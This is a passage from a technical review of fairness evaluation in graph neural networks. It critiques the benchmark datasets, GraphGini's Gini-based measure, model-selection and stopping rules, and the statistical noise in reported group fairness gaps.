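The paper interprets the weak group scores of the individual fairness methods as a potential trade-off. In this table, though, InFoRM and GUIDE mostly left ΔSP about where it was, which suggests that they fail to address group fairness more than that they sacrifice it. In one test on Credit, the individual fairness penalty even improved group fairness, since removing it from FairGI raised ΔSP and ΔEO along with MaxIG.

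FairGI has the best scores in every column, but its individual bias on NBA, about 220 times smaller than the GCN's, may not reflect a real gain in fairness. Because the measure squares differences, shrinking every output to a fifteenth of its size would reduce the bias by about as much. The rise in AUC from 74.2% to 79.3% doesn't rule this out, since AUC ignores scale. A ranking measure such as NDCG would help to settle the question, but the paper doesn't report one.

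GraphGini, the method of Sirohi and colleagues, also aims at both kinds of fairness, but by "group fairness" it means that each group has the same level of individual fairness, as GDIF does. The two papers use the term differently, which is why Sirohi and colleagues credit GUIDE with combining group and individual fairness while *Bridging the Fairness Divide* describes it as ignoring group fairness. A firm that hires all the men and none of the equally qualified women would have a ΔSP of 100 points, but Sirohi and colleagues point out that it can be group fair by GraphGini's definition.

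The two senses also disagree in the benchmark by Dong and colleagues. GUIDE had the best GDIF on Pokec-z, but it raised ΔSP from 10.2 to 15.8 points.

For individual fairness, GraphGini adapts the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. With $S_{ij}$ for the similarity of two nodes and $z_i$ for a node's output, the weighted version is

$$\text{Gini} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j S_{ij}\,|z_i - z_j|}{2n \sum_i |z_i|}$$

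For Ana, Ben and Cara, whose scores were 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the Gini coefficient is $1.12/9.6$, or 0.117. Unlike the weighted sum of squares, it doesn't change when every score is divided by ten, which is an advantage. But it is awkward to use in training because it isn't differentiable everywhere, so GraphGini minimises the weighted sum instead. This sum is not in general an upper limit on the Gini coefficient, although Sirohi and colleagues say it is. For the three clients, the sum is 0.268, but dividing the scores by ten reduces it to 0.00268, which is below the Gini coefficient of 0.117.

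In one experiment on Credit, they divided the clients into six clusters and reported both measures. Compared with a vanilla GCN, GraphGini reduced the weighted sum by 94%, or about 76% after taking the square root to allow for the squaring. The Gini coefficients within the clusters fell by only 3% to 52%, so part of the improvement in the weighted sum probably comes from smaller outputs.

GraphGini also adjusts the weights of accuracy, individual fairness and group fairness automatically, so that all three objectives train at similar rates. This saves manual tuning, but similar training rates don't make the resulting balance morally right. The main experiments compare GraphGini with FairGNN and NIFTY, among others, and report AUC, the weighted sum and the ratio between groups. They don't report ΔSP or ΔEO, so they can't show whether GraphGini reduces the gaps that most of this literature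 calls group unfairness.

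## What the test datasets can and cannot show

REDRESS raised ΔSP on some graphs and lowered it on others (see the last section), so how fair a method appears depends partly on which graphs researchers test it on. Most papers on fair node classification choose from the same six graphs. The table lists the versions that Qian and colleagues examined.

| Graph | Nodes | Links | A link joins | Label | Sensitive attribute |
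|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1,000 | 21,742 | Clients with similar credit accounts | Good or bad credit risk | Gender |
| Recidivism (or Bail) | 18,876 | 311,870 | Defendants with similar criminal records and demographics | Bail or no bail | Race |
| Credit | 30,000 | 1,421,858 | Card holders with similar spending and payments | Default or no default | Age, split at 25 |
| Pokec-z | 67,797 | 617,958 | Friends on a social network | Field of work | Region |
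| Pokec-n | 66,569 | 517,047 | Friends on a social network | Field of work | Region |
| NBA | 403 | 10,621 | Players who interact on Twitter | Salary above or below the median | US or other nationality |

The last three graphs record real contacts between people. Agarwal and colleagues built the first three in 2021 from tables of individual records, linking people with similar records even if they had never met. Agarwal and colleagues present the Recidivism task as deciding who should get bail, but the courts had already released everyone in the data, so the label can't be the court's decision.

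### Links that repeat the records

Suppose a lender has a table of clients' incomes and debts, and links clients with similar figures. Anyone with the table could redraw the graph, so the links add no information to it. If $X$ stands for all the clients' features, $A$ for links computed from those features and $Y$ for the labels, then

$$P(Y \mid X, A) = P(Y \mid X)$$

Averaging over such links can still help by reducing noise, especially when the lender has few labels to learn from. But it also blurs each client's own figures, so an MLP trained on the exact figures may do better.

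Qian and colleagues counted the links between every combination of label and sensitive attribute. We can use these counts to work out how often links join people who share a label or sensitive attribute, and compare that with the rate expected if links were made at random.

| Graph | Same label (%) | Same label by chance (%) | Same sensitive attribute (%) | Same sensitive attribute by chance (%) |
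|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 59 | 58 | 80 | 57 |
| Recidivism | 78 | 53 | 52 | 50 |
| Credit | 74 | 66 | 96 | 84 |

In the German dataset, the links are strongly related to gender but almost unrelated to credit risk. Averaging over neighbours therefore gives a GCN plenty of information about a client's gender and very little about whether the client will repay. In Recidivism, the links are strongly related to the label and almost unrelated to the sensitive attribute, though the features may already contain whatever information the links add about the label.

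### The MLP comparison

Many papers on fair GNNs compare new methods only with other GNNs. Qian and colleagues included an MLP in their comparison. They tuned each model separately on each graph, used the same model selection rule for all of them, and averaged the results of five runs.

| Accuracy (%) / ΔSP (points) | MLP | GCN | FairGNN | NIFTY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 71.4 / 7.3 | 71.5 / 36.7 | 69.8 / 1.8 | 70.4 / 4.8 |
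| Recidivism | 88.1 / 0.8 | 84.5 / 7.4 | 84.5 / 7.3 | 77.7 / 5.0 |
| Credit | 76.9 / 2.3 | 73.6 / 11.5 | 73.4 / 4.4 | 73.5 / 8.6 |
| Pokec-z | 65.2 / 2.8 | 69.4 / 4.8 | 66.0 / 2.4 | 64.5 / 3.5 |
| Pokec-n | 67.4 / 6.6 | 70.2 / 7.8 | 65.7 / 5.8 | 65.6 / 5.7 |
| NBA | 67.3 / 4.0 | 72.0 / 2.0 | 70.3 / 1.9 | 62.4 / 6.2 |

On Recidivism, the MLP reached an accuracy of 88.13% with a ΔSP of 0.76 points, compared with 84.49% and 7.43 points for the GCN. The MLP also beat both fairness methods on accuracy and ΔSP. This is good evidence that a model doesn't need these links to predict the label. It is weaker evidence that the MLP is fairer, because the two models had almost the same ΔEO (4.4 and 4.3 points), and a perfect classifier would have a ΔSP of 7.5 points, close to the GCN's.

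On the German dataset, the GCN was no more accurate than the MLP, but its ΔSP was five times as large and its ΔEO was 28.8 points, compared with 3.3 for the MLP. This is roughly what one would expect from links that follow gender rather than credit risk.

Qian and colleagues conclude that the main fault of all six graphs is that their links lack meaningful information. Their table doesn't support this for the three real networks, where the GCN was 2.7 to 4.7 points more accurate than the MLP. They argue that if the links were informative enough, the fairness methods would also beat the MLP, and on the Pokec graphs those methods mostly didn't. But those results could equally be due to weaknesses in FairGNN and NIFTY. On NBA, FairGNN kept most of the GCN's advantage.

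Their point about the size of the gaps is stronger. If a GCN is already nearly as fair as an MLP, a fairness method has little to improve, and on NBA the gaps are too small to measure properly. The published accuracies are consistent with a test set of 213 players, and about 57 of them would belong to the smaller nationality group, based on the group shares that Pérez-Peralta and colleagues report. With groups that small, a model that ignored nationality would have an average ΔSP of about 6 points by chance, as large as the largest NBA gap in the table.

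### Models that approve everyone

The MLP probably only appears fair on Credit. Over five runs, its mean ΔSP was 2.26 points with a standard deviation of 4.51, and its mean ΔEO was 1.78 with a standard deviation of 3.56. Four zeros and one positive value would give a standard deviation of twice the mean, as seen here. The accuracy figures fit the same pattern, since four runs at 77.9% and one at 73.0% would give the published mean of 76.91% and standard deviation of 1.94. Because 77.9% of the labels on Credit are positive, the MLP almost certainly predicted positive for everyone in four of its five runs.

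In the remaining run, the MLP would have had a ΔSP of 11.3 points, close to the GCN's. Its higher AUC (71.4% against 67.6%) still suggests that it ranks clients better.

German has the same problem. A lender that approved everyone would be right for 70% of clients and have an F1 of 82.4%. FairGNN had the smallest ΔSP on German in the audit, with an accuracy of 69.8% and an F1 of 82.1%.

Liu and colleagues compared eight fairness methods on the German dataset in 2025, and all had accuracies between 69.7% and 70.2%. Their own method, FairMIB, had the smallest gaps, with a ΔSP of 0.38 points and a standard deviation of 0.76. Four runs that approved everyone and a fifth with an accuracy of 71.2% would reproduce FairMIB's published means and standard deviations for accuracy and F1. When approving everyone is about as accurate as any other method, ranking models by ΔSP mostly favors those that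 approve everyone.

### Two requirements and ten kinds of link

Qian and colleagues propose that the links in a useful test graph should both improve predictions and amplify bias. A model then loses accuracy if it ignores the links and becomes less fair if it uses them carelessly, so a method has to use them without picking up their bias.

To construct such graphs, they divide the nodes into four groups by sensitive attribute and label. There are ten kinds of link between these groups. Same-label links generally help a GCN and the others hurt it, so a designer who gives one group more of the helpful links can decide whom the GCN will serve well. The recipe has four steps:

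1. Draw each node's sensitive attribute and label together, using chosen probabilities for the four combinations.
2. Draw one list of random numbers whose average depends on the label, and another whose average depends on the sensitive attribute.
3. Join the two lists to form the node's features.
4. For every pair of nodes, add a link with the probability assigned to that kind of pair.

Their first synthetic graph, Syn-1, has 5,000 nodes in four groups of about equal size. These are its link probabilities, with A and B for the two values of the sensitive attribute:

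| | A, label 0 | A, label 1 | B, label 0 | B, label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, label 0 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| A, label 1 | | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| B, label 0 | | | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| B, label 1 | | | | 0.006 |

A node in A with label 0 has about 17.5 neighbours on average, 12.5 of them with the same label. A node in B with label 0 has about 11, 7.5 of them with the same label. On these nodes, the GCN was 95.4% accurate in A and 78.9% in B, while the MLP, which does not use the links, was 81.9% accurate in A and 76.5% in B. The links therefore raised accuracy by 13.5 percentage points in A and 2.4 in B.

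In Syn-2, the groups differ in size and the features are noisier. Qian and colleagues say they adjusted the noise to lower the MLP's accuracy and so increase the benefit of the links.

| Accuracy (%) / ΔSP (points) | MLP | GCN | FairGNN | NIFTY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn-1 | 78.8 / 1.8 | 87.0 / 11.0 | 85.1 / 1.8 | 80.2 / 15.8 |
| Syn-2 | 71.0 / 10.5 | 79.0 / 22.0 | 74.7 / 1.2 | 73.1 / 31.9 |

Both requirements hold here, and FairGNN passes the test. On Syn-1 it keeps most of the GCN's accuracy, and its gap is as small as the MLP's. NIFTY's gaps are larger than the GCN's, possibly because its training switches a recorded attribute, while half of the features in these graphs contain traces of group membership.

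### Editing the links

Qian and colleagues also changed the links in German, Recidivism and Credit. On German, they removed 4,000 links between men with different labels and added 2,500 links between clients of the same gender and label. On Recidivism, they removed 40,000 links between defendants of different races who both had label 0, and added links between defendants of the same race and label. On Credit, they only removed links between clients with different labels in the larger age group.

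For two of these edits, the size given in the text doesn't match the published counts. The text reports 30,000 removed links for Credit, but the total falls by 300,000. For Recidivism, it reports 39,000 added links, but the total rises by 44,000.

| Accuracy (%) / ΔSP (points) | MLP | GCN | FairGNN | NIFTY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited German | 71.4 / 7.3 | 82.1 / 24.5 | 77.5 / 18.9 | 74.4 / 4.3 |
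| Edited Recidivism | 88.1 / 0.8 | 92.2 / 10.0 | 91.6 / 9.3 | 80.5 / 5.4 |
| Edited Credit | 76.9 / 2.3 | 82.6 / 16.9 | 79.0 / 6.8 | 75.7 / 6.9 |

The MLP's results are unchanged because it doesn't use the links. The GCN now beats it on all three graphs, but this was almost certain because Qian and colleagues used the labels, which the models have to predict, to choose which links to add and remove. Their description doesn't say that they left out the test nodes.

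The effect is easiest to see on Credit. The edit raised the share of label-0 clients' links that lead to other label-0 clients from about 29% to 68%. Label 0 almost certainly marks the defaulters, so a GCN can then identify many of them from their neighbours, but no lender could draw this graph without already knowing who will default.

On Recidivism, the overall share of links between people with the same label stayed at 78%, yet the GCN's accuracy rose from 84.5% to 92.2%. The smaller class gained somewhat more same-label neighbours, which may explain part of the increase. The new links also differ from the original ones because they join people at random within a race and label, rather than based on their records. If the counts are right, these links gave each defendant between four and five more same-label neighbours on average.

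The GCN's win results from the editing, so it isn't evidence about whether graphs help in credit or bail decisions. The edited graphs are still reasonable controlled experiments, like Syn-1 and Syn-2, on how a method behaves when links are both informative and biased. It would help to edit the links in stages and report results at each stage, to show how informative the links must be before each method outperforms the MLP.

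The second requirement is only partly met. The GCN had a larger ΔSP than the MLP on every edited graph, but on Recidivism the two models had nearly the same ΔEO (4.5 and 4.4 points). On German, the edit made the GCN fairer, lowering its ΔEO from 28.8 points to 6.2.

There is also a case for keeping graphs on which an MLP is more accurate than a GNN. A lender deciding whether to use a GNN needs to know that the simpler model may be more accurate, and could not learn this from a benchmark that includes only graphs on which GNNs do better.

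### Two graphs from Twitter

Sport and Occupation, the other new graphs, avoid the circularity because their links record who follows whom on Twitter. For Sport, Qian and colleagues matched professional athletes to their accounts. For Occupation, they started from randomly chosen users, added those users' followers, and repeated this for up to six layers, keeping people they could identify as working in computer science or psychology. To create each user's features, they used BERT, a language model, to turn the user's tweets into lists of numbers, then averaged those lists. For athletes, they used only the first five tweets.

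About 95% of the links in each graph join people with the same label, compared with 50% by chance on Sport and 56% on Occupation. The GCN accordingly beat the MLP, by 28 points on Sport and 3 on Occupation. The margin on Sport may be large partly because five tweets contain little information about an athlete.

On Occupation, ΔSP rose from 21.4 points with the MLP to 25.2 with the GCN, and ΔEO rose from 13.1 to 16.0. Both ΔSP figures are below the 33.5 points that a perfect classifier would have, so the rise in ΔSP could come from better predictions. The rise in ΔEO is better evidence of added bias. FairGNN reduced ΔSP to 22.8 and ΔEO to 14.9, and its accuracy was less than a point lower.

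These graphs are more realistic networks than the edited ones, but their prediction tasks are less like real decisions. If a model mistakes a baseball player for a basketball player, nobody is denied a loan or a job. The base rates on Sport also make a small ΔSP incompatible with high accuracy, as the previous section showed.

### How the linking rule changes the scores

When a researcher turns a table into a graph, the rule for linking records can change the fairness scores. De Oliveira and Berton found this in *A Comparative Analysis of Graph Construction Methods for Fairness* by comparing three rules on German and two other tables. The nearest-neighbour rule links each person to the $k$ most similar people. The mutual rule keeps a link only if each person is among the other's $k$ nearest. The sequential rule starts with the people who have the fewest links, which prevents a few people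 from collecting very many.

Their models saw labels for only 10% of the training data. An algorithm called label spreading passed these labels along the links to everyone else, and an ordinary classifier then learned from the given and inferred labels together. They measured the ratio of the groups' approval rates, where 1 is best, and the mean of the two equalized odds gaps, where 0 is best. These are the averages of 30 repetitions on German:

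| Linking rule | AUC (%) | Approval ratio, gender | Odds gap, gender (points) | Approval ratio, age | Odds gap, age (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 67.7 | 0.951 | 9.6 | 0.932 | 11.1 |
| Mutual | 66.0 | 0.981 | 10.7 | 0.955 | 10.5 |
| Sequential | 66.2 | 0.977 | 10.0 | 0.946 | 12.0 |

For gender, the mutual rule is the fairest by the approval ratio and the least fair by the odds gap. The differences are small, but only the links changed, while the records and the learning procedure stayed the same.

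De Oliveira and Berton attribute the worse approval ratios under the nearest-neighbour rule to unequal numbers of links. In five of six combinations of dataset and attribute, that rule produced both the largest difference in average degree between groups and the worst ratio. They compared only three rules, so this evidence is suggestive at best. Their final classifier uses the links only indirectly, through the inferred labels. The linking rule might matter more for a GNN, which uses links in every prediction, but they didn't test one.

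### One name, several graphs

Papers often compare their results with earlier results on "Credit" or "Pokec-n", but the same name can refer to different graphs. The next table compares the number of links in three benchmarks: one by Qian and colleagues, one by Dong and colleagues, and *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs*.

| Graph | Qian and colleagues | Dong and colleagues | Knowledge graph benchmark |
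|---|---|---|---|
| German | 21,742 | 24,970 | Not used |
| Recidivism | 311,870 | 403,977 | 642,616 |
| Credit | 1,421,858 | 200,526 | 304,754 |
| Pokec-n, large | 517,047 | 729,129 | 1,100,663 |
| Pokec-n, small | Not used | Not used | 36,827 |

Some of these differences come only from how links are counted. A link between two people counts twice if the software stores it once in each direction, and many programs also link every node to itself. Doubling the 311,870 links in Qian and colleagues' Recidivism graph and adding 18,876 self-links gives 642,616, the figure in the knowledge graph benchmark. The same calculation works for the large Pokec-n and Pokec-z graphs.

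For Credit, subtracting 30,000 self-links from 304,754 and halving the rest does not reconcile the two versions. It leaves 137,377 links, about a tenth of the number in Qian and colleagues' version, so these are different graphs. Under plain averaging, a typical client's own record makes up about 1/96 of the average in the larger graph and 1/10 in the smaller one.

Neither convention explains Dong and colleagues' link counts. Their German graph has 15% more links than Qian and colleagues', and their Recidivism graph has 30% more. On Pokec-n, they may have counted a link each time one user lists another as a friend, so pairs who list each other count twice and other pairs count once.

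The AUC of a GCN on "Credit" varies too, from 62.6% in Dong and colleagues' benchmark to 67.6% in Qian and colleagues' benchmark and 73.0% in Agarwal and colleagues' paper. The papers also use different training procedures, so we can't tell how much of the variation comes from the links.

Pokec-n has 66,569 nodes in its large version and 6,185 in its small one, but the difference in usable test data is much smaller. According to the knowledge graph benchmark, only 6,299 users in the large version have both a label and a sensitive attribute, and the rest contribute only features and links. The labels differ more. About 45% are positive in the small version and 28% in the large one, so a model that always predicts negative has an accuracy of 55% on the small version and 72% on the large one. The features differ too, with 69 per user in Qian and colleagues' Pokec-n and 266 in the knowledge graph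 benchmark's.

Even descriptions of the same dataset version can differ. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues use the small Pokec-n, and their link count matches the knowledge graph benchmark's once we subtract the self-links. They report that 95% of links join users from the same region and 59% join users with the same label, while the benchmark gives 59% for region and 95% for label. The benchmark probably swapped the two figures, since Dai and Wang also count about 95% of Pokec links within a region.

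### What recent papers use

Researchers still use the old graphs. In 2025, Liu and colleagues tested FairMIB on German, Recidivism, Credit and both large Pokec graphs, and in 2026, Oldenburg and colleagues included Credit, NBA and Pokec-n in their link prediction study. Liu and colleagues call all five of their datasets "real-world", as Dong and colleagues do with theirs, but German, Recidivism and Credit connect real people with artificial links.

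Liu and colleagues also have no MLP among their baselines, so readers can't tell from their results what the graph contributed. On Recidivism, FairMIB had an accuracy of 85.6% and a ΔSP of 1.2 points, while Qian and colleagues' MLP had reached 88.1% and 0.8 the year before. FairMIB had the smaller ΔEO, 1.2 points against 4.4. The two papers may have split the data differently, however, so these results may not be directly comparable.

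Newer alternatives include the co-authorship networks that Dong and colleagues built from AMiner and the graphs of people in the knowledge graph benchmark. The benchmark paper criticises the existing datasets as small, synthetic or lacking in variety, but keeps several of them for comparison. Qian and colleagues proposed replacement graphs, but the benchmark does not include them, and neither Liu and colleagues nor Pérez-Peralta and colleagues used them.

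Pérez-Peralta and colleagues (June 2026) used NBA, the two small Pokec graphs and two graphs they built from tables. One of those two is a new German graph, which links each client to the ten most similar clients and uses age instead of gender as the sensitive attribute. Its links are about as uninformative as those in the old German graph, since 60% join clients with the same label, compared with 58% by chance.

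They did include models that ignore the links. Averaged over the five datasets, the best of their own graph methods had an accuracy of 70.2% and a ΔSP of 6.0 points. Reweighting, a 2009 method that changes how much each training record counts, had 70.3% and 5.2 points without using a graph. In the text, the graph method ranks first by distance to the ideal model, but in the table reweighting is slightly closer (30.5 against 30.7). Both figures have spreads of more than four points, so the two methods are effectively tied.

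## How training and model selection change the scores

Two teams can run the same method on the same graph and report different fairness gaps, because training produces many models and each team has to choose one. A GNN's predictions can change after each epoch, or pass through the training data. Researchers also try different hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that they fix before training. Training for 1,000 epochs with each of 20 combinations of hyperparameters gives 20,000 candidate models.

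Researchers usually fit candidate models on one part of the data (the training set), choose one using a second part (the validation set) and score it on a third (the test set). If only accuracy matters, they can choose the model with the highest validation accuracy. In a fairness experiment, however, the most accurate model may have a large gap, and the model with the smallest gap may be too inaccurate to be useful, so researchers need a rule for weighing accuracy against the gap.

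### Three rules in use

Qian and colleagues found three such rules in published code. The threshold rule, from FairGNN's code, discards every epoch whose accuracy or AUC is below a preset minimum, then picks the fairest remaining epoch, as measured by ΔSP and ΔEO. The loss rule, from NIFTY's code, picks the epoch with the lowest validation loss. The AUC rule picks the epoch with the highest validation AUC.

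Agarwal and colleagues used two of these rules in one paper. They selected models by validation loss for their own method, NIFTY, but by AUC for FairGNN, a competitor. They reported that NIFTY's ΔSP was 36% lower and its ΔEO 30% lower than those of the baseline methods, but some of that advantage may come from the difference in selection rules.

To test how much the rule matters, Qian and colleagues applied all three to NIFTY on German:

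| Rule | Accuracy (%) | AUC (%) | F1 (%) | ΔSP (points) | ΔEO (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 69.2 | 62.0 | 81.4 | 2.58 | 0.63 |
| Loss | 69.2 | 64.8 | 80.3 | 8.16 | 4.62 |
| AUC | 61.6 | 64.3 | 68.6 | 5.55 | 1.02 |

The first two models are equally accurate, but one has three times the ΔSP of the other. In a second set of results for NIFTY on German, in the paper's appendix, ΔSP is 1.67 under the threshold rule, 1.09 under the loss rule and 6.86 under the AUC rule. The loss rule gave the smallest gap in this set but the largest in the first. Neither set includes a spread, and every accuracy matches a whole number of correct predictions out of 250 test clients, so these are probably single runs. The results show that the choice of rule can change the reported gap by several points, but not which rule produces the fairest models.

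The AUC rule has a consistent weakness, because AUC ignores the cut-off. In the appendix, NIFTY's accuracy was lowest under this rule on German (65.6%), Recidivism (70.3%) and Credit (60.4%).

FairGNN on NBA is the extreme case. The model chosen by AUC had the highest test AUC of any selection rule, 79.8%, but it predicted a below-median salary for every player, with an accuracy of 47.9% and an F1 of 0. ΔSP and ΔEO were both 0, as they are for any constant predictor, so the model would look like the best one in a table with only AUC and the two gaps.

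The loss rule is also hard to apply evenly, because fairness methods often add their own penalties to the loss. Choosing the lowest loss can therefore mean something different for each method.

### A rule with adaptive thresholds

Qian and colleagues propose one rule for all methods. It has five steps:

1. After each epoch, record accuracy, AUC, F1, ΔSP and ΔEO on the validation set.
2. Find the highest accuracy, AUC and F1 reached during training, which may come from different epochs.
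3. Multiply each of them by 0.95 to get three minimum scores.
4. Among the epochs that meet all three minimums, choose the one with the smallest sum of ΔSP and ΔEO.
5. Repeat with 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.91 and 0.90, and replace the choice whenever a newly admitted epoch has a smaller sum.

Suppose a training run includes these four epochs, and AUC and F1 fall in proportion to accuracy:

| Epoch | Accuracy (%) | ΔSP + ΔEO (points) |
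|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 200 | 77 | 12 |
| 300 | 73 | 9 |
| 400 | 70 | 1 |

At the 0.95 level, the minimum accuracy is 76%, so the algorithm selects epoch 200. At 0.91, the minimum falls to 72.8%, and epoch 300 replaces epoch 200. Epoch 400 never qualifies. Any epoch that passes at 0.95 also passes at 0.90, so the published algorithm gives the same result as a single 90% threshold, except when two epochs tie. If the search stopped at the first level with a qualifying epoch, it would select epoch 200 instead.

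The rule contains a value judgement about how much accuracy to give up for fairness. A model may lose up to a tenth of its best accuracy, whether the gaps shrink a little or a lot. In the example, the rule allows a loss of four points of accuracy to reduce the gaps by three points (from epoch 200 to 300), but excludes a further loss of three points that would reduce the gaps by eight. It also gives ΔSP and ΔEO equal weight, although the two gaps rest on different moral claims.

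The thresholds are relative to each method's own best scores, so a weaker method has to meet a lower standard. Allowing a drop of a tenth can also lose more than a tenth of a model's advantage over random guessing. If the best AUC is 75%, the rule accepts 67.5%, which gives up 30% of that advantage.

The F1 threshold would exclude the NBA model that predicted a low salary for everyone, but not a model that approves everyone on German. Such a model has an accuracy of 70% and an F1 of 82.4%, compared with 71.5% and 80.0% for Qian and colleagues' GCN. Only the AUC threshold could exclude an epoch in which the model approves everyone, and if it didn't, that epoch would be selected because its fairness gaps are zero. This may be why models that apparently approved everyone appeared in Qian and colleagues' results on German and Credit. A minimum for balanced accuracy would exclude them.

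*Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs*, by Yuya Sasaki, includes a rule with an explicit exchange rate. It maximises

$$\text{accuracy} + \text{F1} - 0.5\,(\Delta_{SP} + \Delta_{EO})$$

so one point of accuracy is worth two points of either gap. If F1 equals accuracy in the four-epoch example, this rule chooses epoch 100, with gaps that sum to 20 points. It is no better at excluding constant predictors. Approving everyone on German scores 152.4, against about 119 for Qian and colleagues' GCN.

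### How much of the variation comes from the stopping rule

Sasaki tested eight methods with four GNN architectures (backbones) and three rules for stopping training. One rule maximises accuracy alone, another maximises F1 alone, and the third maximises the mixed score above. Sasaki used Shapley importance, which divides credit among factors that act together, to estimate how much each choice contributed to the differences in scores.

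Suppose the method alone explains 40% of the variance in ΔSP, the stopping rule alone explains 30%, and the two together explain 80%. The method adds 40 points if we count it first and 50 if we count it second, an average of 45. The stopping rule adds 30 or 40, an average of 35. Their shares of the 80 points are 56% and 44%. With three factors, we average over all six possible orders.

| Graphs and measure | Method (%) | Backbone (%) | Stopping rule (%) |
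|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-synthetic, ΔSP | 55.1 | 6.5 | 38.4 |
| Social, ΔSP | 84.4 | 0.9 | 14.7 |
| Knowledge, ΔSP | 48.5 | 4.0 | 47.4 |
| Semi-synthetic, ΔEO | 12.3 | 39.2 | 48.5 |
| Social, ΔEO | 69.1 | 1.1 | 29.7 |
| Knowledge, ΔEO | 48.3 | 2.3 | 49.5 |

On knowledge graphs, the stopping rule affected both gaps about as much as the fairness method did, but on social graphs the stopping rule accounted for only 14.7% of the variation in ΔSP. Sasaki suggests this may be because researchers so often evaluate their methods and backbones on Pokec.

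The shares also depend on which methods and stopping rules Sasaki included. BIND finished only on the two small Pokec graphs, where its ΔSP was unusually large with a GCN backbone and the accuracy rule (14.8 and 11.0 points, compared with 7.9 and 7.1 for the vanilla GCN). This probably increased the share attributed to the choice of method on social graphs. A wider range of stopping rules would probably increase the share attributed to stopping rules. Because the shares add up to 100%, they don't show how much variation the three factors left unexplained.

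On YAGO, one of the knowledge graphs, changing the backbone and stopping rule lowered ΔSP more than adding a fairness method did. With a GCN backbone and the accuracy rule, the vanilla model had a ΔSP of 24.4 points, and the fairest method had 12.5. With an H2GCN backbone and the mixed rule, the vanilla model's ΔSP was 7.3, though its accuracy was also much lower, 58.9% instead of 69.9%. The backbone's 4% share on knowledge graphs suggests that most of this change came from the stopping rule.

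Sasaki also found that FairGNN and the vanilla models were more sensitive to the stopping rule than NIFTY and FairSIN were. That comparison uses percentage changes, which are misleading when a gap is close to zero. On Wikidata, FairGNN's ΔSP rose from 0.22 points in the first set-up to 1.15 in the second, an increase of more than 400% but less than one point.

### Noise from small test sets

Even with a fixed selection rule, a gap measured on a small test set is imprecise. German has 690 men and 310 women, so a random quarter contains about 172 men and 78 women. If a model approves both groups at a true rate of 0.7, the standard error of the difference between the observed rates is

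$$\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 \times \left(\frac{1}{172} + \frac{1}{78}\right)} \approx 0.063$$

or 6.3 percentage points. The signed difference averages zero, but ΔSP discards the sign. The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, times its standard deviation. A model with no true gap therefore has an average ΔSP of about 5 points.

The next table shows the same calculation for other graphs, using each graph's base rate as the approval rate and assuming that a quarter of the nodes are in the test set. The exception is NBA, which probably has 213 test players.

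| Graph | People in each group | Standard error (points) | Average ΔSP with no true gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | 156 and 57 | 7.7 | 6.2 |
| German | 172 and 78 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| Credit | 6,829 and 671 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Recidivism | 2,390 and 2,329 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

Credit has more test clients than Recidivism but a larger standard error, because one of its groups is small.

These figures assume that decisions are independent. In a graph, linked clients share information, so their predictions tend to be correlated. If German's clients came in same-group clusters of ten, and decisions within a cluster had a correlation of 0.1, the variance would be 1.9 times as large and the standard error would be 8.6 points.

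ΔSP is less noisy when a model approves nearly everyone. With no true gap between groups, the average ΔSP on German is 1.9 points at an approval rate of 97% and zero at 100%. A mean ΔSP below one point on German is therefore a reason to check the approval rate. *One Fits All* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.76 points for FairINV, a method that infers groups instead of using a recorded sensitive attribute. FairINV's F1 was 82.36%, almost the same as the 82.35% that approving everyone would give.

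### What happened when others reran the methods

Several papers have run FairGNN and NIFTY on German with a GCN backbone. These are their mean ΔSP values and spreads:

| Paper | Vanilla GCN | FairGNN | NIFTY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | 36.7 ± 11.6 | 1.8 ± 3.2 | 4.8 ± 1.7 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 36.3 ± 4.6 | 3.5 ± 2.2 | 2.6 ± 2.3 |
| Dong and colleagues | 32.4 ± 1.9 | 14.2 ± 0.8 | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

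In all three papers, the vanilla GCN has a much larger gap than either fairness method, well beyond sampling noise. The papers disagree about whether FairGNN or NIFTY is fairer. The difference between the two methods is too small to settle the question in the first two papers, but it is 14 points in the third. Dong and colleagues selected models by validation loss, while Qian and colleagues selected for small gaps. This could explain much of FairGNN's worse result, but the two papers also used different versions of the German graph, so we can't isolate the effect of the selection rule.

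In *Reproducibility study of FairAC*, De Jong, Meijer and colleagues (2024) reran FairAC, a method that fills in missing node features while trying to remove sensitive information. They confirmed the original finding that FairAC reduces gaps between groups at similar accuracy. However, they needed the original code for many training details and had to ask its developers which random seeds to use.

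The FairAC paper reports results for the fairest model with an accuracy above 65% and an AUC above 69%. On Pokec-z, FairAC's accuracy was 65.3%, barely above the minimum. A threshold rule gives no credit for extra accuracy, so it can select models whose accuracy is close to the minimum.

The gaps on NBA are suspiciously small. Over three seeds, ΔSP averaged 0.09 points for FairAC and 0.14 for a vanilla GCN. Even a model that treated both nationalities alike would have a ΔSP below 0.3 points in only about 3% of runs. Gaps this small would be unsurprising if the code had searched many epochs for the smallest gap on the same players used to compute the final score. The paper describes training and evaluation nodes but doesn't mention a separate validation set.

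In *Reproducibility Study Of Learning Fair Graph Representations Via Automated Data Augmentations*, Nijdam, Sprott and colleagues (2024) reran GraphAIR, which alters a graph's links and features to hide the sensitive attribute. They confirmed two of the original paper's three claims but only partly reproduced the other, that GraphAIR consistently outperforms other methods.

| Graph | Accuracy, original (%) | Accuracy, rerun (%) | ΔSP, original (points) | ΔSP, rerun (points) |
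|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | 69.4 | 68.5 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Pokec-n | 67.4 | 65.8 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Pokec-z | 68.2 | 65.2 | 2.1 | 1.3 |

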